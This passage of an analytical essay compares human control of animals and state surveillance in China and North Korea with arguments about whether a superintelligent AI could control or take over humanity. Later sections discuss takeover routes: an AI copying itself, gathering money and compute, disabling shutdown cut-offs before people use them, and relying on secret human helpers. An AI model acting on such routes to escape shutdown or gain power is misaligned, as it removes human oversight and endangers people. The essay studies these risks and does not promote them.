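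Chinese websites employ censors who read posts by hand and delete them, mostly within 24 hours. To capture posts before they were deleted, researchers built software that downloaded them from 1,382 sites soon after they appeared, then checked repeatedly which had been removed. In the first half of 2011 they collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from video games to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Censors had removed about 13% of posts overall. The political sensitivity of a topic mattered less than one might expect. Censors removed 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16% on the least sensitive.

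The researchers then found 87 surges in discussion and traced each to an event. For each surge, they subtracted the share of posts that censors removed at other times from the share removed during it.

| Event behind the surge | Average change in the share of posts removed |
|---|---|
| Protests and other events that might bring people together | +27 percentage points |
| Government policies | −1 point |
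| Other news | −4 points |

Censors removed posts about such gatherings whether or not the writer called on anyone to act. They deleted about 80% of posts during these events, and posts by the government's supporters were no less likely to be deleted than those by its critics, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in one province. Censors heavily deleted posts about the rush, although it had nothing to do with the government. They also deleted local praise for an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported, probably because he had a record of organising people.

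In a later experiment, published in 2014, the same three researchers wrote their own posts and submitted them to 100 Chinese sites at random. The results again suggested that censors targeted posts related to collective action. This makes it less likely that the first study misread which posts the censors disliked.

Not everyone accepts that this is the censors' main aim. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites research on censorship orders which found that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two findings may describe different stages of censorship, since the 2013 study could not measure arrests, automatic keyword blocking or what people decided not to write. Its data also come from 2011, before Xi Jinping came to power and tightened controls on speech.

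### Students with an open internet

In an 18-month experiment between 2015 and 2017, Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether censorship fails once people have a way round it by giving university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives the number of students as 1,800, while SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary, gives 1,400.

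Access alone made little difference, because most students did not use it to look for political news. The researchers encouraged some of them to read foreign news for four months, partly by paying $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the *New York Times*'s Chinese site. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. Around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, they spent an average of about nine minutes on the paper's site, compared with two for students who had only received access, according to American Economic Association figures. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves, Lantern reports.

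The reading made the students more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government, and led more of them to plan to study abroad. According to Lantern, the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile on a combined measure of knowledge and attitudes. These changes lasted, whereas most of the effect of a single conversation with an AI persuader faded within months.

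The students did not spread the news far. When one of them learned of a censored event, a roommate became only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. If each newly informed student taught one other at that rate, 100 informed students would become about 115. The total would be higher if each had several roommates, but the news would still stop spreading unless people passed it on much more often. Chen and Yang calculated that China's censorship could survive even if many more citizens gained access to the uncensored internet. A censor can therefore leave some ways around its controls, as long as few people care to use them.

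### The protests of November 2022

China's zero-COVID policy, which aimed to stamp out every outbreak, came closer to tight control of a large population than almost anything else in recent history. Officials sealed buildings, tested whole cities and made people carry a phone app whose colour determined whether they could enter a shop or board a train. In spring 2022 they kept most of Shanghai's 25 million people at home for about two months. This took a great deal of labour. Early in the pandemic the government said nearly four million community workers were enforcing the rules, about one for every 350 people. At first the policy also mostly suited citizens, many of whom wanted protection from the virus.

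Officials could also use the health-code app for purposes unrelated to Covid. In June 2022 officials in Henan province turned the codes of 1,317 people red, mostly to stop customers of failed rural banks from gathering to demand their money. The public outcry led the authorities to punish five of the officials.

On 24 November a fire in a block of flats killed ten people in Urumqi, a city that had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many people believed that lockdown barriers had slowed residents' escape and the rescue, but officials denied this. Over the next few days crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and more than a dozen other cities. Many held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to resign. Censors deleted videos of the protests, but for a weekend people copied them faster than the censors could remove them.

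Dense surveillance failed to prevent the protests. People may have hidden their views less on lockdown than on other subjects, since everyone had been through it and could guess what the neighbours thought. Surveillance was much more effective at suppressing the protests once they had begun. Police filled the protest sites, searched phones for foreign apps and used location data to find people who had been there. Within days the streets were mostly quiet, and some arrests came weeks later.

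On 7 December the government abandoned most of the policy. The protests probably hastened this, but the government had begun to relax the rules two weeks before the fire, local authorities were running out of money, and the Omicron variant was spreading too fast to contain. Many old people had not received enough vaccine doses when the policy suddenly changed. Hong Xiao and colleagues later estimated that there were 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the following two months. The protesters got the change they had asked for, but the party stayed in power and identified many of them.

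### Regimes that last

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union lasted. In the 1990s the state failed to feed its people and at least hundreds of thousands died in a famine, but no uprising followed. North Koreans belong to neighbourhood units of a few dozen households, each with a leader who reports to the authorities. They need permits to travel, their radios receive only state stations, and a serious political offence can send a whole family to a prison camp. In Kuran's terms, the government has raised everyone's threshold for joining a revolt and made it nearly impossible for people to learn each other's thresholds.

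North Korea also relies heavily on confinement. South Korea received 2,914 North Korean defectors in 2009, mostly by way of China. After North Korea sealed its border during the pandemic, the number fell to 63 in 2021.

Few North Koreans dare to criticise their government, but it has less control over their daily lives, including how they buy food. When the ration system collapsed during the 1990s famine, people began trading in illegal markets, which the state has never eliminated. In 2009 it tried to suppress the trade by replacing the currency and limiting how much old money each household could exchange. Prices soared, and people were angry enough that officials raised the limits and the prime minister reportedly apologised.

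North Korea's regime is one of several autocracies that have lasted for generations. China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949 and Cuba's revolutionary government since 1959. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way found that autocracies born in violent social revolutions last much longer than others, because the fighting destroys rival centres of power and leaves a united elite with a loyal army. Most autocracies lack those origins, and many have fallen to coups by their own officers. The durable ones show that a small group can keep everyone else out of power for several generations, which is a much narrower form of control than directing what people do. There is little reason to expect these regimes to collapse soon, though Iran shows that outsiders could easily miss the signs.

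### What AI has added to surveillance

The best evidence on government use of AI concerns facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments bought more of this technology after unrest in their area, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. The study used 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. The contracts also helped the companies develop new products. According to MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges*, the researchers describe a cycle in which unrest leads to government purchases, which help companies develop better tools for suppressing unrest.

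However, the records of unrest come from news reports. If governments that bought cameras also became better at suppressing reports, unrest would have fallen less than the records show. The data also end two years before the blank-paper protests, which took place in some of the world's most heavily filmed cities.

More recently, in March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples, apparently meant to teach a language model to flag sensitive posts in China. The priority topics included labour disputes, pollution and food scandals, and one example was a complaint about police extorting money from business owners. The censors of 2011 left much of this ordinary criticism of local officials alone. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for tracking the journeys of Uyghurs,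 a mostly Muslim minority, by comparing travel bookings with police records. These cases are good evidence of what officials want, but they don't show that the systems worked.

### Which limits AI would loosen

AI would greatly reduce the labour needed for surveillance. To match East Germany's ratio of secret police staff and informers to population, China would need about 19 million of them. The Stasi bugged around two million telephone conversations. If each lasted ten minutes, listening to them all would take one person about 190 years of full-time work. Software can now transcribe and search recordings like these very cheaply. An informer might still learn things that people never say near a phone, but a government could watch far more people than the Stasi did without recruiting their friends as informers.

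The government's dependence on loyal agents decided what happened in Leipzig. Armed machines that obeyed every order would have acted against the 70,000 people there if ordered to, and a dictator who had such machines would have less to fear from a coup. As in Finnveden et al.'s lock-in argument, this works only if the machines are loyal, and the danger would then come from whoever trains them or can tamper with them.

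Hidden preferences are harder to deal with, because surveillance gives people a reason to hide what they think. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". The more a government punishes dissent, the less honestly its citizens behave, and the less an AI can learn from records of their behaviour. Using data on Chinese censorship, he found that an AI censor became less accurate as earlier repression increased, and that it did worst in crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem. People who confide in a chatbot might reveal much more than they would in public, at least until they learned that the government was reading. A government that cannot identify its opponents can still frighten everyone, as North Korea's does.

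Errors in reports to the top have a similar cause. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to announce record harvests, and the government claimed 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million. The state took its share based on the false reports, which left many villages without enough to eat. Satellites and AI could now check a harvest without asking any official, so a ruler could avoid that mistake. They would help less where officials choose what the system measures, or where its engineers are afraid to let it produce unwelcome results. Honecker had accurate reports and ignored them, so better ones would not have saved him.

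## Whether the evidence carries over to a superintelligence

The mixed record of shepherds, farmers, pest controllers and governments suggests a simple argument against the idea that an AI could closely control humanity:

1. More intelligent agents control groups of less intelligent ones only imperfectly.
2. A superintelligence would stand to people as people stand to other animals.
3. A superintelligence would therefore control people only imperfectly.

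The first premise is true, but "imperfectly" covers everything from a farmer's control of 50,000 hens to the Australian soldiers' failure to control emus. The conclusion is just as vague, since it would hold even if a superintelligence could control people as well as farmers control hens. The record also depends on what the controllers wanted, since a farmer who gets the eggs doesn't need to direct each hen's movements.

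The second premise, which both sides rely on, is that people would be to an AI roughly what other animals are to people. Cegłowski's cat example is reassuring only if this holds for cats, and warnings that an AI would treat people like ants need a similar assumption. Humans differ from other animals in ways that affect how well anyone can control them, and some of these differences would help an AI while others would help people.

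### Language, copies and learning

Grace (2023) thinks humans don't trade with ants because nobody can tell ants what to do or promise them sugar in return. She is responding to people who cite ants as a reason to doubt that an AI would trade with humans. Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as clearing pipes or chasing insects off crops. By her rough estimate, a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day, and $5 worth might be enough to draw it away from foraging. For that price it could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

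An AI could do both with people. A cow has to be shocked before she learns what a virtual fence's warning sound means, but a person can learn from a sign that the fence is live. Language makes possible the hiring and blackmail that Gray mentioned, and it also lets a controller lie to people and give them new tasks immediately.

Grace is fairly hopeful, concluding that even very unequal parties can gain from a deal as simple as one side moving out of the other's way. She accepts that people might eventually have no skill an AI lacks, which would leave them with less to offer an AI than ants have to offer us. Her argument makes trade more plausible, but we can infer little from it about the terms or about whether a much stronger party would keep its promises.

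An AI could also copy itself, as Gray noted. Readers of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* point out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while copying an AI might take seconds or minutes. With enough computing power, an AI could assign a copy to each person to watch them and to persuade or direct them.

Control can also improve with knowledge, as it did when scientists learned how often screwworm flies mate. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day. A system that learned efficiently could gain a lot of social knowledge from them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that some knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, and that societies will limit how fast such experiments can go. Both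 points may be right. An AI could quickly learn which arguments people find convincing, but it would have to wait years to see how a society adapts to a new kind of government.

### Resistance and retaliation

People can discover that someone is controlling them, warn others and change their behaviour on purpose. Protesters can change tactics by the next march, much faster than captive ants, which need generations to evolve new defences.

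This advantage depends on people recognising what is happening. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants cannot suspect this because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer is writing about how to instruct a superintelligence, but the story also applies to resisting one, since it might have options that people could not imagine.

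Still, people can sometimes act against a danger they do not understand. In 1854 the doctor John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump, three decades before Robert Koch showed which bacterium causes the disease. People who noticed that something was harming them might likewise find a way to interrupt it. They would be much less likely to succeed if the harm came all at once, or if they didn't recognise it as harm.

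People also have technology, including AI. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that the fair comparison is between an AI with long-term goals and people who use AI systems for short-term tasks. Edelman later commented (as benedelman) that coordination and the threat of mutual destruction could stop an AI with harmful goals, provided it was not significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries. A superintelligence by definition far exceeds the best humans, so this condition holds only if people's own AI systems close most of the gap. Those systems would also have to be loyal, and systems built in similar ways might share the same faults.

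Retaliation can help a less intelligent side because many conflicts, unlike chess, can leave both sides worse off. One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose a driver loses 1 point by swerving and each driver loses 10 in a crash. If one driver visibly removes their steering wheel, the other can only swerve and lose 1 point or crash and lose 10, however intelligent they are.

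A government might similarly arrange for data centres to lose power automatically if an AI took certain actions. The threat would work only if the AI knew about it, needed the data centres and could not disable the mechanism first. An AI could also commit itself before people did. Deterrence therefore gives people some protection while they control something the AI needs, but less as the AI acquires its own power stations and factories.

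### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Both sides also assume that the relation between people and animals reflects a general rule about intelligence. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* found no such rule among other species, and argues that the human case is a sample of one. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that elephants do not rule gnats. Even if humans dominate because they crossed some threshold, we don't know whether there is another one above them.

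Barak and Edelman suggest, by analogy with computing, that there might not be another threshold beyond human intelligence. Any machine above a fairly low threshold of complexity can run any program that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. Above that threshold, a machine's total resources matter more than the sophistication of its parts. They think humans passed a similar threshold, and that language, printing and the internet then let people combine their abilities. One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* likewise argued that a species either accumulates culture or does not, so an AI could differ from humans only in speed.

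However, speed could give an AI a decisive advantage even if no second threshold exists. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second does in one second what a machine performing a million a second would need almost 32,000 years to do. Another reader imagined waking for only one day a month while everyone else carried on as usual, and being overwhelmed after a few such days by what had changed.

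Culture also explains why early humans had so little power. People with brains much like ours have existed for about 200,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Grace compares a stone-age genius, who struggles to fetch a pot of water, with an average modern American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. She infers that an AI somewhat smarter than one person would not match a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

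This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system, but a much weaker one against a takeover by millions of copies of a system that has read most of what people have written. Grace herself expects AI systems to absorb information and coordinate better than people, and thinks AI with the combined capability of a million present-day civilisations could probably take over.

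Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Technology has made modern people far more powerful than their ancestors, with little change in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing, and propose using audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs to keep capable systems from gaining power.

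AI Futures Project answers that "intelligence" can be a useful word even if it is hard to define precisely, and compares it to size. People could argue over whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a human, but a jumbo jet clearly is. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, objects that counting people and their AI as one unit credits every improvement in AI to the people. In chess, teams of humans and computers once beat computers playing alone, but according to the essay, the humans had become useless by about 2013.

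Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate the argument from chess and reply that chess is unusual because speed matters so much in it. They think that in most other fields chance limits what anyone can achieve, and that people are already close to that limit. They make the testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

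There is some evidence against the first prediction. *AI is not normal technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters. If the trend continued, they would catch up by mid-2027. Matching the best forecasters would not contradict the prediction, though, because AI would have to be clearly better than them. The second prediction is mostly untested, because the persuasion experiments asked people to give up very little. The essay also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. These are grave warnings, but they don't show how often an AI could get people to harm themselves.

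Power is the better measure of what an AI could do to people, and an AI without money, legal rights or access to machinery would start with little of it. But people keep deciding how much access to give AI. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and says most of this use happened without a formal decision by their hospitals.

### Planning years ahead

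Barak and Edelman mainly argue that intelligence helps less as plans get longer. They think companies and countries, like the weather, become unpredictable beyond a certain point. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

The evidence includes Swedish men's cognitive test scores from their assessments for military service. The average score is about 5, and the standard deviation is two points.

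| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

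Doctors and economists score higher on cognitive tests than chief executives and politicians, whose decisions have longer-term effects. Barak and Edelman add that if intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of intelligence, about three standard deviations above average.

The data do not support much of this. Scores rise with company size, although larger firms involve more people and more uncertainty. The Swedish scale also stops at 9, so no group could average 11, which is three standard deviations above the mean. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), which applies Heninger's work on chaos to AI, adds that executives may need charisma as well as intelligence. A company that selects for both will get less intelligence than one that selects for intelligence alone. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence may bring less benefit in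 a chaotic system, but doubts that the benefit falls close to zero.

AI systems have also become much better at longer tasks since Barak and Edelman wrote, when GPT-3 was a leading language model. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. This rose from four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a 240-fold increase. Reliability on long tasks is still a weakness. If the chance of failure stays constant from hour to hour, the chance of completing a task of *T* hours is

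2^(−*T*/16)

That gives a 50% chance of success on a 16-hour task but only about 0.1% on a 160-hour task, which is four working weeks. At the paper's rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of task completed half the time would reach about 2,000 hours, or a working year, in roughly four years. This is only an extrapolation, and most of the measured tasks involve software, which gives quicker feedback than politics does.

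Even if Barak and Edelman are right about long plans, an AI might not need a detailed one. Money, computing power and allies are useful in almost any future, so an AI can gather them without knowing how events will turn out. It can also adjust as it goes, as a shepherd does. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest against a complicated secret plan in which every step depends on the one before.

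### Whether chaos protects people from manipulation

A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating that person's brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that chaos could make this impossible, because even a nearly perfect copy of the brain would soon behave differently from the original. In neurons that behave chaotically, a small error typically grows about 2.7-fold in less than a second. Even if that took a full second, the error would grow about 10²⁶-fold during a one-minute conversation, unless it reached its maximum size first.

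Simulating a brain is hard for other reasons too. Researchers mapped the connections between all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but by 2023 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm. AI Impacts suspects that rules of thumb about people, such as imagining oneself in their position, may predict behaviour better than a detailed model of their neurons. It suggests checking how successfully people have brainwashed one another, which would give some idea of the limit.

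The argument rules out manipulating people by simulating their brains in detail, but a manipulator has easier methods. AI Impacts acknowledges that parts of the brain are not chaotic. We can predict that someone will leave a burning building or open a letter from the tax office without modelling their neurons, and the AI systems in the persuasion experiments moved opinions without simulating anyone's brain. A system in conversation can also read each reply before choosing its next argument, so its errors need not build up for a minute. Chaos makes it harder to dictate exactly what a given person will say or do, which hinders some forms of tight control, but it offers much less protection against bribes, threats or ordinary lies.

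### What chess shows about predicting an outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can predict that a superintelligence would succeed without being able to say what it would do. They give the example of the chess program Stockfish in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of superintelligence. An ordinary player cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win.

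Chess ratings make this precise. A player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, according to Grace, so the result can be practically certain even between two humans.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of a detailed takeover story as proof that a takeover is impossible. But it assumes that the AI is already the stronger player in the contest that matters. In chess both sides start with equal forces, see the whole board and follow fixed rules. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) cautions that real conflicts involve imperfect information and random shocks. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) makes a related point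 about the program AlphaZero, whose skill at chess gave it no power away from the board. The paper's authors would bet their life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, choosing one move a day together, won a single one, yet they conclude that superintelligence is not omnipotence.

Chance helps the weaker side less when a conflict has many rounds. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round will win more than half of 100 rounds about 82% of the time, and more than half of 1,000 rounds 99.9% of the time. Luck matters most when a few events decide the conflict. That would be the case for an AI that people could shut down after one mistake, or for people who could not recover from one defeat.

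Winning at chess is also closer to confinement than to tight control. Stockfish limits its opponent's good options until none remain, but the opponent still chooses which legal moves to play.

### How an AI could harm people without controlling them closely

People have wiped out many species whose behaviour they could not direct. Europeans discovered Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, in 1741, and hunters had killed the last ones within 27 years. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early 19th century, and the last known one died in 1914. Other species disappeared because people cleared their habitat or brought rats to their islands, often without intending harm.

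The failure to exterminate rats shows that removal can be difficult too. Like rats, humans live almost everywhere, eat many foods and learn quickly, but they breed more slowly. A population that can grow by at most 4% a year shrinks if it loses more than about 3.8% of its members annually, while a pest that triples each year shrinks only if it loses more than two-thirds. Human survivors who hid and planned could still be very hard to find.

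Many warnings about AI are about humans being removed rather than controlled. In *The Problem*, MIRI predicts that humanity will go extinct by default unless governments halt the development of superintelligence. Evidence that people are hard to direct does not contradict that prediction.

People could also lose influence without dying or taking orders. Chimpanzees in a reserve decide where to sleep and whom to groom, but have no say in whether a government sells the forest. Grace describes how something similar could happen to people gradually, as AI systems acquire money and other resources. She doubts it would happen easily, because an AI's earnings would normally go to its owner and the AI might have no legal right to hold property. If those rules remained in force, the systems' owners might gain most of the power.

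Whether an AI needs tight control depends on what it is trying to achieve.

| Aim of the AI | What it needs from people | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a short task | Ordinary cooperation, if any | Usually none |
| Keep running | That nobody shuts down its computers | Exclusion from certain places and systems |
| Get physical work done before it has robots | Enough willing or deceived workers | Bargaining or deception |
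| Take land, energy and materials | That nobody can stop it | Exclusion, confinement or removal |
| Decide who governs | Acceptance, or a lack of organised resistance | One collective choice, then exclusion from power |
| Make people live in a particular way | Obedience in most things, for years | Tight control |

An AI with only a short task has little reason to seek power. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* notes that, to have such a reason, an AI would have to care about consequences far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and the power to be useful. In Grace's example, a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time raising money for better chess training.

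Tight control is necessary only when the goal concerns how people behave. A dictator might use an AI to make everyone practise a religion, or a badly designed AI might try to make people act happy all day. Even an AI that relied on people to run its power stations and factories would not need tight control, since employers already get such work done without directing their workers' lives at home.

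Imperfect control would still protect people from some of the other plans, especially those that depend on secrecy. Suppose an AI needs 20 human helpers and each has an independent 95% chance of keeping the secret. The chance that all 20 keep it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A single leak could give people time to shut the AI down. An AI that had its own robots, or whose plan could survive discovery, would not have to take that risk.
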